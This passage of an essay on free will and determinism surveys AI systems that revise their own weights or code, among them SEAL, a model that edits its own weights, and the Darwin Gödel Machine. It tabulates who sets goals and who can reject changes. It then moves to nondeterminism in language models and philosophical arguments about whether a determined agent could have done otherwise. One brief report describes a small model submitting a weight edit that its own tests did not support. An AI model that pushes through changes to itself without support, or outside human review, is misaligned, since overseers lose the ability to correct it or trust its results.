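Zweiger and colleagues' own system, SEAL, goes further and writes the material for changing its weights. They compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. For factual passages it works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, which the researchers call a self-edit.
2. A training program updates the weights by gradient descent, using the passage and the list as its data.
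3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers' program compares the scores from several self-edits and trains the model to write more like the best one.

Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding the implications the model drew from the passage raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the full loop, with 50 passages in each, accuracy reached 47.0%. For the puzzles, the self-edit also specified settings such as the learning rate. After the model was trained to write self-edits, 72.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 20% before. The researchers tested only eight puzzles, all picked because they could be solved with the best known settings.

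When GPT-4.1, a larger model, wrote the implications instead of the model itself, accuracy on single passages was 46.3%, almost the same as SEAL's. The gap was wider when the model learned 200 passages together, with accuracy of 43.8% for SEAL and 39.4% with GPT-4.1's material. Zweiger and colleagues also point out that one model could write the edits and another could learn from them.

SEAL also forgets. Its performance on earlier passages gradually declined as the researchers applied one self-edit after another. The model proposed the edits, but the researchers supplied the questions and answers, and their program selected which edits to encourage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code. In both studies, however, the model could specify only training data and settings, while people fixed the method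 that turned these into new weights.

Fan and colleagues removed that fixed method. They gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems, and blocked gradient descent. In each session, the model looked for the cause of its failures, wrote code to change a copy of its weights, and ran the changed and unchanged versions on the same problems. In the main series of sessions, the researchers' software then checked the edit once on problems the model could not otherwise use, and the model either submitted the edit or withdrew it.

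The model's main fault was often failing to finish its answers. On one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. Over the first eight sessions, it withdrew its edits in five and submitted them in three. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of space. The improvement was real, but it seems to have come more from fixing this fault than from greater mathematical ability. Smaller models from the same family did badly. One with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

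Fan and colleagues' description of the model as continuing to get better needs some qualification, because every session started from the original weights, so a later edit replaced the earlier one instead of building on it. The version that did the editing also stayed the same throughout its session. Still, this model had more control than SEAL's, because it could test a change and reject it. The researchers set the standard for that decision. They asked for fewer unfinished answers with no loss of accuracy, and for no edit if none achieved this. They also recommend that a person confirm every such revised model before anyone uses it.

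A model can make the same kind of change to a different model. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a fault in a small language model by altering its weights, raising its score on a mathematics test sixfold. The small model was therefore revised by another system and did not revise itself.

Two other projects let changes accumulate. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes agents that train each "night" on the episodes they gathered while working, starting from the previous night's weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* covers a Google method in which a model periodically stops taking input, moves recent information into its long-term weights, and practises on examples it has generated. The architecture is fixed, and people define the training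 rules. Google has published the method as research but has not announced it as part of a product.

It is not yet clear how best to combine such updates with notes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares learning in context with learning in the weights and suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience.

### Rewritten code

In the early 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives it tools for running commands and editing files. The loop has five steps:

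1. A selection rule picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examines records of its past attempts at coding tasks and proposes an improvement to its own program.
3. It writes the improvement into a copy of that program, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents go on to a larger test.
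5. Agents that still work join the archive, including those that score worse than their parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the improvements were ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

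Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It improved early on and then levelled off, which suggests that as agents got better at coding, they also got better at improving agents. But the language model inside the agents never changed during the runs. When the researchers replaced it with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program scored 19% and the best revised program 59.5%. The improvement was in the code around the model, and a different model could use it.

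The researchers set the goal by choosing the tests. The agents proposed changes, but what happened to those changes depended on the tests and on a selection rule that no agent could alter. Strictly speaking, no agent changed itself either, because the original stayed in the archive and the change appeared in its descendant.

Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by the performance of whole lines of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying the system editable as well.

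Companies are also using models to develop the models that will replace them. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. This work produces a new model, so it is closer to a teacher training a successor than to someone changing their own habits.

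### The same questions about a person

| | Who sets the goal? | Who proposes the change? | Who tests it? | Who can reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | The company | A training program, using responses to Composer's work | The company | The company |
| In-context learning | Usually the user | The user, and the model's own earlier words | Usually nobody | The user |
| Voyager | Researchers overall, GPT-4 task by task | GPT-4 | The game and a second instance of GPT-4 | The second instance |
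| SEAL | Researchers | The model | Questions that the researchers supplied | The researchers' program |
| Fan and colleagues' model | Researchers | The model | The model, then the researchers' software | The model, and any person who must approve it |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers | The current agent | Coding tests | A fixed set of rules |
| A child learning to read | Parents and school | Mostly teachers | Teachers | The child, with difficulty |
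| An adult learning London's streets | The trainee, within the licensing rules | The trainee and any tutors | Examiners and the trainee | The trainee, by giving up |

The answers for a young child are similar to those for Composer. Adults decide that the child will read, choose the books and correct the mistakes. The child's own attempts are essential, as are Composer's. Some changes are even less directed. Children pick up an accent by listening and talking, usually without anyone proposing it or testing the result, and an adult who wants to lose an accent may find it very hard.

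The trainee taxi drivers had much more control, since they chose the career and could leave it. But other people influenced those choices. A trainee may have wanted the job because a parent did it, or because their schooling had left them no alternatives, and they probably studied in ways they had learned at school. It would be unfair to hold an AI system's training against it because others began the process, but overlook the same fact about a person.

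One remaining difference is that a trainee can change the goal itself, for example by deciding after a year that evenings with the family matter more. SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine had no comparable way to replace test scores with another goal. Voyager could choose its next task, but not whether to keep discovering things.

In another respect, Fan and colleagues' model had more control than any trainee taxi driver. It could inspect the weights it was about to change, try the change on a copy, and discard it with no lasting effect. The new drivers had become worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory, and they could not have found this out in advance or undone it.

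## Are the outputs really determined, and does self-revision loosen them?

A language model's output depends on its architecture, its weights, the context so far, the latest input and, usually, a random draw. Architecture alone does not determine what a network does. The single unit described earlier kept the same architecture but gave different outputs for the same inputs when one of its weights changed.

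### Where the random draw comes in

A language model calculates a score for every word that could come next. Suppose an agent is about to name a train, and the candidates "9:10", "10:40" and "12:15" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. (Real models score many thousands of words and word fragments.) The software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a word = e^(score ÷ *T*) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ *T*) for all the words

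Here e is about 2.718, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high scores. At temperature 1, the three powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by *T* doubles them to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the word with the highest score.

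At any higher temperature, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects "9:10", one between 0.67 and 0.91 selects "10:40", and anything higher selects "12:15". A draw of 0.70 would therefore select "10:40" at temperature 1 but "9:10" at temperature 0.5.

The draw is usually determined as well. Most software generates random-looking numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same series, so an engineer who records the seed can repeat the draws exactly. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered a computer whose program includes throwing a die or an electronic equivalent. He wrote that people sometimes described such a machine as having free will, though he would not do so himself. He added that one cannot normally tell by watching a machine whether it has a random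 element, because a program that uses the digits of pi can behave similarly.

### Different answers at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a language model does not choose its words by random draw, so the same request should produce the same answer every time. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. It gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times.

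All the answers were identical for the first 102 words and word fragments, which included the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each word becomes part of the context for the next ones, so a single difference can affect everything after it.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it rounds 1234 down to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238, which it rounds up to 1240. When two words have almost equal scores, such a difference can change which one ranks higher.

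Thinking Machines Lab found that the order varied mainly because a server handles several users' requests together and divides up the sums differently depending on how many there are. What one user reads can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had thought the order varied because a chip's many processors finish their work at unpredictable times, but repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result each time. After the lab rewrote the calculations to keep the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

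The correction makes a model slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how engineers built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models. Outputs can still vary when people change equipment. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured how answers diverge across hardware, software and levels of numerical precision.

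This variation doesn't require a gap in the chain of causes. The server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same requests from everyone, so other people's requests are an outside influence, like the light from Sirius in the earlier example. The results show that a tiny numerical difference can grow into a different text, even though digital machines absorb small physical disturbances. This qualifies Turing's view that digital machines are free of the sensitivity found in the universe at large, where, he wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

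### A fixed rule for changing weights

When self-revision changes a system's weights, it also changes the rule that leads from inputs to outputs, so it may be unclear whether any fixed rule still governs the system. Ashby (1947), a psychiatrist who became a pioneer in the study of self-regulating systems, thought there was much evidence that the nervous system was fully determined and also reorganised itself. He wrote in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* that people had widely denied that a machine could do both.

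The conflict disappears if we count the weights as part of the system's state. Imagine a machine with a single weight, *w*, which is either 0 or 1. It follows two instructions:

1. Output = input XOR *w*. (XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise.)
2. Then *w* becomes the output.

If *w* starts at 0 and the input is 1, the output is 1 and *w* becomes 1. If the input is 1 again, the output is now 0. Someone who could see only the inputs and outputs might think that the machine had behaved at random, or that its rule had changed. But a table of four rows covers everything it can ever do:

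| *w* before | Input | Output | *w* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table never changes. Together with the starting value of *w*, it fixes the output for any sequence of inputs, so from *w* = 0 the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 always produce 1, 0, 0, 1. A lamp with a single push button works the same way. The first press turns it on and an identical second press turns it off, but the lamp's wiring and current state still determine what each press does.

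The same argument applies to systems of any size. Let *s* stand for everything in the system that can change, including its weights, and let *x* be the input. Then:

next *s* = *F*(*s*, *x*)

*F* covers both how the system produces outputs and how it changes itself. For a network in training, *F* includes gradient descent. For a program that rewrites its own code, the code is part of *s*, and *F* includes how the computer runs whatever code is there. If random draws affect the result, they are a further input, and *F* still does not change. In a brain, *s* would include synapse strengths, and *F* would be the physical and chemical laws that govern them.

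Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, concluded that neither a machine nor an organism can change its own organisation by itself. In his argument, summarised in the online notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, "organisation" means the rule that leads from each state to the next. If that rule seems to vary with the system's state, the real rule is a larger one that does not vary. The conclusion follows from Ashby's definition but has little to do with what people usually mean by a change in someone. A taxi driver who has learned 25,000 streets has changed, even if the same laws of chemistry applied before and after.

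Turing's account of learning machines allows for both ideas. He asked how such a machine's rules could change if they should completely describe how it will react to whatever happens to it. He answered that those complete rules stay the same, and that learning changes only rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", which hold temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws while the Constitution stays the same. In the small machine above, the table is the permanent rule, and "an input of 1 gives an output of 1" is a temporary one.

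So a determined system that revises itself is still determined, though its past matters more. A machine with no random draws and no memory, whether in changing weights or elsewhere, always responds to the same input in the same way. The small machine's response to a 1, however, depends on whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s so far, and on where *w* started. If *w* had started at 1, the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 would have produced 0, 1, 1, 0, the opposite result at every step. For anyone who believes that determinism rules out free choice, the brain's ability to rewire itself therefore doesn't solve the problem. A compatibilist, who doesn't need the outputs to be undetermined, can value self-revision for other reasons, such as the taxi driver's ability to avoid a wrong turning the second time.

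### How determined is a brain?

Brains vary much more than computers do in how they respond to the same input. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) note in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* that even single nerve cells and synapses can behave differently when their input stays the same. A cell may send its pulses at slightly different times, or send a different number of them, from one occasion to the next. One source of this variation is chance fluctuation in the number of molecules involved. Neuroscientists call the variation noise, and Peter Tse gives it a part in his account of free will. The word means only that the variation does not come from the signal, so the movements of the molecules may or may not be determined.

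Maye and colleagues looked for the origin of such variation in fruit flies. They glued each fly to a small hook, suspended it inside a plain white drum and measured its attempts to turn for half an hour. Nothing in the drum changed, but the flies kept making sudden turns at irregular intervals. There were more long intervals than there would have been if plain noise had caused the turns and spaced them like the clicks of a Geiger counter. The order of the intervals also had a structure that disappeared when the researchers shuffled them. Equations of the kind that can produce chaos forecast the turning better than simpler ones did.

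The researchers concluded that a largely deterministic process in the fly's brain generates the variety, with some noise added. They still call the behaviour indeterministic, because the process is too sensitive to its starting conditions for anyone to predict exactly. "Unpredictable" would be a better word, since chaotic systems can be deterministic. An experiment on turning cannot settle whether the fly's brain magnifies any truly undetermined events.

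Evolution may have favoured this variability. Brembs (2010) argues in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* that animals benefit when rivals, prey and predators cannot easily predict them. For example, male house flies follow a fleeing female with a delay of only about 30 milliseconds, so a female that dodged in a regular pattern would be easy to catch.

The best-known experiments on free will concern the timing of awareness, not determinism. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to move a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, and to report where a rotating pointer had been when they first became aware of the intention. A slow build-up of brain activity called the readiness potential tended to begin at least 300 milliseconds before the reported moment, according to *Decoding time from space*, and many people concluded that the brain decides before the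 person does. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that activity drifts up and down at random and that a movement begins when it crosses a threshold. Averaging many recordings backwards from the movement would then always show a rise, even if the person had not yet decided when the rise began. They tested this by interrupting people with unpredictable clicks and asking them to press a button at once. The fastest responses followed a build-up that had started before the click, when nobody could have known it was coming. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, found no link between the early build-up and people's reports that they were preparing to move, after setting aside the cases in which it was too late to stop. Researchers still disagree about what the build-up is,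 but it is now weak evidence that the brain has already decided. *The performance of mind* points out that Libet's participants had also consciously decided to make the movement before the build-up began, leaving only the timing open.

Because of this noise, premise 1 (what a brain does next follows from its structure, state and input) is safer if weakened to the claim that these three things fix at least the probability of each outcome. Most of the worry about free choice remains, because a person did not choose those probabilities any more than they would have chosen a single fixed outcome.

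### What chance and unpredictability add

Suppose an engineer replaces the train-booking agent's seed with a physical source of truly undetermined numbers. The agent's outputs would no longer be determined, but the scores and probabilities would be exactly the same. The agent would still book the 10:40 on a draw of 0.70, and it would be no better at finding the train the traveller needs. Raising the temperature to 2 would leave more to chance. The probabilities would be about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the agent would pass over its highest-scoring train almost half the time. Chance by itself gives an agent no extra control over what it does. Libertarians are familiar with this difficulty, which is the basis of the objection that undetermined choices are a matter of luck.

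An experiment on people suggests the same. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019), 18 people rated charities and then saw them in pairs. In some rounds, each person chose which of the two should receive $1,000. In others, both charities received $500 whichever key the person pressed. The choices agreed with the person's earlier ratings 91% of the time when they mattered and 52% of the time, about chance, when they did not. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary presses but not clearly before the deliberate choices, as one would expect if random fluctuations settle the first kind and the person's values settle the second.

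There was only moderate evidence that the potential was completely absent before deliberate choices. People had no reason to follow their preferences when both charities got the same amount, so the 52% is no sign that they had lost control. Still, in the rounds where noise probably settled which key a person pressed, the key press revealed almost nothing about their preferences. If noise had settled the $1,000 donations in the same way, the participants would have had less control over where the money went.

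Chance can be useful when something tests its results. Turing recommended giving a learning machine a random element, because learning is a search for behaviour that works, and trying possibilities at random can be quicker than going through them in order. In Ashby's homeostat, a machine for studying adaptation, a higher level reset the lower level's connections at random if a change in the surroundings pushed certain vital quantities outside their safe range. The machine survived only if the new connections worked. Young songbirds may learn from random variations in a similar way. In all these cases the control comes from the test, since a bird that kept every variation would never learn its song.

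Unpredictability doesn't make a system a chooser either. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its outputs to predict its response to an untried number. The program was deterministic, and being hard to predict didn't give it aims, beliefs or options to weigh.

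A chooser also doesn't have to be unpredictable, as List's example of the drinks order showed. Unpredictability also depends on who is predicting. The 80 descriptions of Feynman would have surprised an ordinary user, but an engineer with a complete record of the server's requests could have reproduced every one. If being unpredictable were enough for choosing, the model would have chosen its words from the user's point of view but not from the engineer's, even though it had done the same thing.

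## Could a determined system have done otherwise?

A traveller books the 9:10 and says afterwards, "I could have taken the 10:40." If determinism is true, events before the traveller's birth had already determined that they would book the 9:10. Whether the remark can still be true depends on what "could" means. Compatibilists have interpreted the word in several ways, and some think freedom doesn't require the remark to be true.

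### The consequence argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument that the traveller had no alternative. It is called the consequence argument because it treats human acts as consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, set out its most widely discussed version. Let P be a complete description of the world at some time before there were people, let L be the laws of nature, and let Q be the statement that the traveller books the 9:10. The argument uses two rules about what people have a choice about:

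- **Alpha:** if something is logically necessary, nobody has a choice about it.
- **Beta:** if nobody has a choice about *p*, and nobody has a choice about the fact that if *p* then *q*, then nobody has a choice about *q*.

It then runs as follows:

1. Necessarily, if P and L are both true, Q is true. (This is determinism.)
2. So, necessarily, if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true. (This restates step 1.)
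3. So nobody has a choice about the fact that if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true. (Alpha)
4. Nobody has a choice about P, because the past is fixed.
5. So nobody has a choice about the fact that if L is true, Q is true. (Beta, from 3 and 4)
6. Nobody has a choice about L, because the laws are fixed.
7. So nobody has a choice about Q. (Beta, from 5 and 6)

Any other human act could take the place of the booking, so if the argument works, determinism leaves nobody with a choice about anything.

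Opponents have mostly attacked Beta, though it seems right in ordinary cases. If nobody had a choice about whether a storm flooded the line, or about the fact that trains can't run on a flooded line, then nobody had a choice about whether the trains ran. But Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. Suppose that nobody tosses a certain coin, though somebody could have. Nobody has a choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, since nobody can make a tossed coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta together then imply that nobody has a choice about the fact that it lands neither way. But somebody does have a choice about that, because they could have tossed the coin.

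McKay and Johnson's counterexample led van Inwagen to revise the argument. Roughly, the new version says that nobody has a choice about a truth only if nobody could have done anything that *might* have made it false. Tossing the coin might have produced heads, so the example doesn't work against this version. But nobody seems to have a choice about the past or the laws even in this revised sense, so the worry behind the original rule remains.

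Other compatibilists accept the rules but reject one of the premises. Some say the traveller could have booked the 10:40, and that if they had, the remote past would have been different. Others say the laws would have been different. Neither group thinks anyone can change the past or break a law of nature. But as Cyr and Gilley point out, most of us assume that the past and the actual laws limit what we can do now, and each reply gives up part of that assumption.

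### Would have, had they tried

G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer interpreted "could" in a way that is easy to reconcile with determinism. According to their conditional analysis, "the traveller could have booked the 10:40" means that the traveller would have booked it if they had tried or chosen to. This may well be true in a deterministic world, since the website was working and the train had seats. It would have been false if the train had been full, so the analysis captures a difference that matters to anyone planning a journey.

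It also gives compatibilists a reason to reject Beta. Suppose that having a choice about a truth means that one would have made it false if one had tried. Nobody who tried to change the distant past, a law of nature or a truth of logic would have succeeded, so steps 3, 4 and 6 are true. But the traveller would have succeeded in booking the 10:40, so step 7 is false, and Beta leads from truths to a falsehood. An incompatibilist will answer that Beta is sound and the analysis is wrong, so the analysis needs independent support.

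The standard counterexample concerns people who cannot try. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2011) describes an agent whose deep obsession makes it psychologically impossible to attempt any action but one. Suppose that action is booking the 9:10. If the agent tried to book the 10:40, the website would sell them a ticket, so the analysis implies that they could have booked it. Most people would say the agent could not have. A defender might add that the agent must also be *able* to try, but would then have to explain this second ability. Saying that the agent would have tried if they had chosen to try only raises the question of whether they could have chosen to.

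List adds a logical test, adapted from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose the obsessive traveller does not try to book the 10:40, and that if they do not try, they cannot book it. It follows that the traveller cannot book it, but not that they would fail if they tried. So "can" does not mean the same as "would succeed if they tried".

According to a newer version of the analysis, people can do otherwise if they have a general disposition to succeed when they try. List's counterexample is a pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. The pianist still has the general ability but can do little at that moment to play better. Blame usually concerns what someone could have done on a particular occasion, which their general ability does not determine.

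The conditional is still useful despite these objections. A traveller who would have caught the later train if they had tried is better off than one who would have failed. But the conditional leaves out whether the person was able to try, which an incompatibilist doubts about everyone.

### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, wanted to know what "can" should mean for a robot deciding what to do. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) approached such questions as problems of program design, and McCarthy (2000) later revised its account of "can". The account treats the world as a set of connected machines that all follow fixed rules. To find out what one machine can do, we replace its outputs with free inputs. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of those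 inputs would produce it. The answer doesn't depend on the rules that determine what the machine will actually send.

McCarthy's example has three machines. The second keeps a running total that starts at 0. At each step it adds whatever the first machine sends, plus twice whatever the third sends. The first machine's rules make it send 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step. The third always sends 0. The total therefore goes 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never 1.

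If we replace the first machine's output with a free input and set that input to 1 at the first step, the total becomes 1. So the first machine *can* bring the total to 1, though it won't. The third machine can't, because while the first machine sends its usual 2, the total jumps past 1 whatever the third adds, and it never goes down.

McCarthy thinks that a program that decides by reasoning needs this sense of "can". If it considered only the action it was going to perform, it would have to know its decision before making it. So it considers everything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

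McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two stages. In the first, the system lists possible actions and works out what each would lead to, without determining which it will take. In the second, it picks the action whose result it prefers. In McCarthy's example, a greedy man called John can take one action that would leave him with $2 million or another that would leave him with $1 million. The first stage represents both futures. The second adds that John prefers greater wealth, and it follows that he takes the action that leaves him with $2 million. The whole process is deterministic, although the first stage uses a theory in which the future branches.

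By this standard, two programs can behave identically though only one chooses. One noughts-and-crosses program might compare the results of its possible moves, while another looks up each position in a table and plays the same moves. McCarthy counts only the first as having free will of this simple kind. He also credits chess programs with a little of it, whereas List does not regard a chess program as a choosing agent.

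One difficulty with McCarthy's "can" is that the answer depends on where we disconnect the outputs. If we treat all of a person's joint movements as free, the person can jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would have that result. If we free the nerve signals to the muscles instead, the person can't jump over the building but can ride a unicycle without having learned. McCarthy suggests imagining an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, where the person's knowledge is. Disconnecting its outputs gives more familiar answers. A person who doesn't know the President's private telephone number can't call the President on it, though they could dial the digits if someone read them out. McCarthy concludes that no single notion of "can" is best and that people use different ones for different purposes.

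The obsessive traveller is a problem here too. The traveller can book the 10:40 if the obsession is inside the part whose outputs we allow to vary, but not if we treat it as an outside obstacle. McCarthy's method allows either division, and he sets blame aside without saying which division matters for it.

An incompatibilist can also object that McCarthy's test examines a different system. The first machine, with its own rules in place, could not have sent 1 at the first step. McCarthy explains why a deterministic program must consider several actions as open to it, but he does not show that more than one is open when everything about the program and its surroundings is held fixed. He is concerned with practical choices, and says he is not trying to console people distressed by determinism. He remarks that East Germany denied its citizens choices, though not the kind of freedom that some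 people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

### Alternatives at a higher level

List agrees with incompatibilists that free will requires a real possibility of doing otherwise, but argues that physical determinism allows it. He thinks the consequence argument rests on confusing what is possible for particles with what is possible for agents.

Suppose a traveller is looking at a timetable, wants to be in town by noon and believes that the 9:10 and the 10:40 will both get there in time. Call this psychological state A. Many different arrangements of particles could give rise to it. The laws of physics lead from one of them, *a*1, to an arrangement in which the traveller books the 9:10 (B), and from another, *a*2, to one in which they book the 10:40 (C).

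| Physical state now | Psychological state now | What the laws lead to | What the traveller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*1 | A | *b* | B: books the 9:10 |
| *a*2 | A | *c* | C: books the 10:40 |

The physical level is deterministic, because each physical state has only one continuation. At the psychological level, one history goes from A to B and another from A to C. These histories are the same up to A and then diverge, which is what List means by indeterminism. This is consistent with there being no psychological difference without a physical one, since the physical states *b* and *c* also differ. So the definition of determinism does not imply that an agent has only one possible action.

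The answer depends on whether A or *a*1 is the right state to consider. List argues for A from both ordinary language and science. The linguist Angelika Kratzer holds that "can" always means "can in view of" something, which speakers often leave unstated. A person can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of the fares. When someone says that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they normally mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of every particle in the universe. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, agrees that compatibilists can make good use of the fact that "possible" depends on context, but questions List's appeal to a special level for agents.

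The scientific part of List's case is that the best theories of human behaviour describe people as having several options. Decision theory, for example, starts from a set of available actions, and adding an option can change what the theory predicts even if nobody chooses it. List holds that we should believe in whatever our best theories of a subject need. If physicists are entitled to believe in electrons on this basis, we are also entitled to believe in options.

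Cyr and Gilley reply that List's alternatives are only a sign of ignorance. If the traveller is in *a*1, C was never going to happen. It appears possible only because the word "A" leaves out the detail that rules it out. They compare this to a video game in which two different strings of code could produce the same scene on the screen. The player thinks the scene could develop in either of two ways, but the string that is running allows only one. A player who learned how the code worked would conclude that the other way had never been available.

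In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) starts from assumptions that List is committed to and connects the two levels in a probabilistic model. In this model, physical determinism does make it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

List gives three answers to the charge of ignorance. First, we should accept each level of description on its own terms if science cannot do without it. Second, saying that *a*1 settles what happens next only repeats that the physical level is deterministic, while indeterminism at the higher level is a claim about what A settles. Third, there may be no bottom level. List and the mathematician Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent. In such a world nobody could say whether things were "really" determined.

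His second answer is correct, since A by itself doesn't settle what the traveller does. But an incompatibilist wants to know whether this traveller, in *a*1, could have booked the 10:40. With the laws fixed, C would have required *a*2 instead of *a*1, and therefore a different physical past. Cyr and Gilley conclude that List has to give up the fixity of the past or of the laws, as earlier compatibilists did. List could say that the traveller's *psychological* past would have been the same, with the same memories and reading of the timetable, and that only this matters when we ask what a person could have done. That is reasonable, but it is a view about which facts to hold fixed, and the diagram of states does not prove it.

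### Why a coin has no options

Branching is also too common to be enough for choice, since coins and the weather branch in the same sense but have no options. "The coin leaves the hand spinning quickly" is compatible with both heads and tails, and "A warm front is approaching" is compatible with both rain and a dry afternoon. Like A, both descriptions leave out physical detail.

Someone who ignored the changeable weight in the small machine described earlier would also find two outputs possible for the same input. List can easily answer this case, because the best explanation of the machine is its four-row table, which includes the weight and allows only one output in each row.

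Coins and weather are harder cases, because nobody can replace their usual descriptions with complete physical ones. List answers a similar objection by distinguishing two kinds of indeterminism. Physicists describe the outputs of a quantum random-number generator as a matter of chance, whereas the human sciences describe people as having options, which they evaluate and choose among for reasons. The same distinction separates the traveller from the coin, since there is no good theory of coins in which they consider heads and tails and prefer one.

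List's view also helps with the objection that a choice left open by the agent's own psychology would be a matter of luck. When Martin Luther refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, he is supposed to have said that he could do no other. List thinks that Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values. Both actions were possible, but he endorsed only one, so his refusal was not a matter of luck, provided that his intention made the difference to what he did.

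This is a good account of how people differ from coins, but it now relies on aims, evaluation and causal control rather than branching, which both have. Someone who doubts that determined agents have alternatives could accept that people have all three. List accepts that people would lack free will if psychologists found a deterministic theory of human behaviour, so that A itself led to only one action. He thinks this unlikely, because factors such as upbringing and genes have so far explained only part of the variation in what people do. By the same reasoning, he holds that AI systems running on deterministic algorithms would have alternatives if the best explanation of their behaviour described them as choosing agents.

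### Doing without alternatives

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the search for alternatives is unnecessary. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he imagined a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action. Black would prefer not to intervene, so he watches Jones and will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. He would then make Jones decide to do it, perhaps by manipulating Jones's brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes.

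Jones could not have avoided the action, because Black would have intervened. But Black had no effect on what happened. If the action was a murder, it seems odd to excuse Jones because of a man who only stood by. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise.

Robert Kane and David Widerker, both libertarians about free will, objected that the story faces a dilemma. Black needs some earlier sign of what Jones will decide, such as a blush. If the sign guarantees the decision, something before the decision already settled it, and no incompatibilist will agree that Jones decided freely. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided the other way, so he had an alternative. Either way, Jones is not both clearly responsible and clearly without an alternative.

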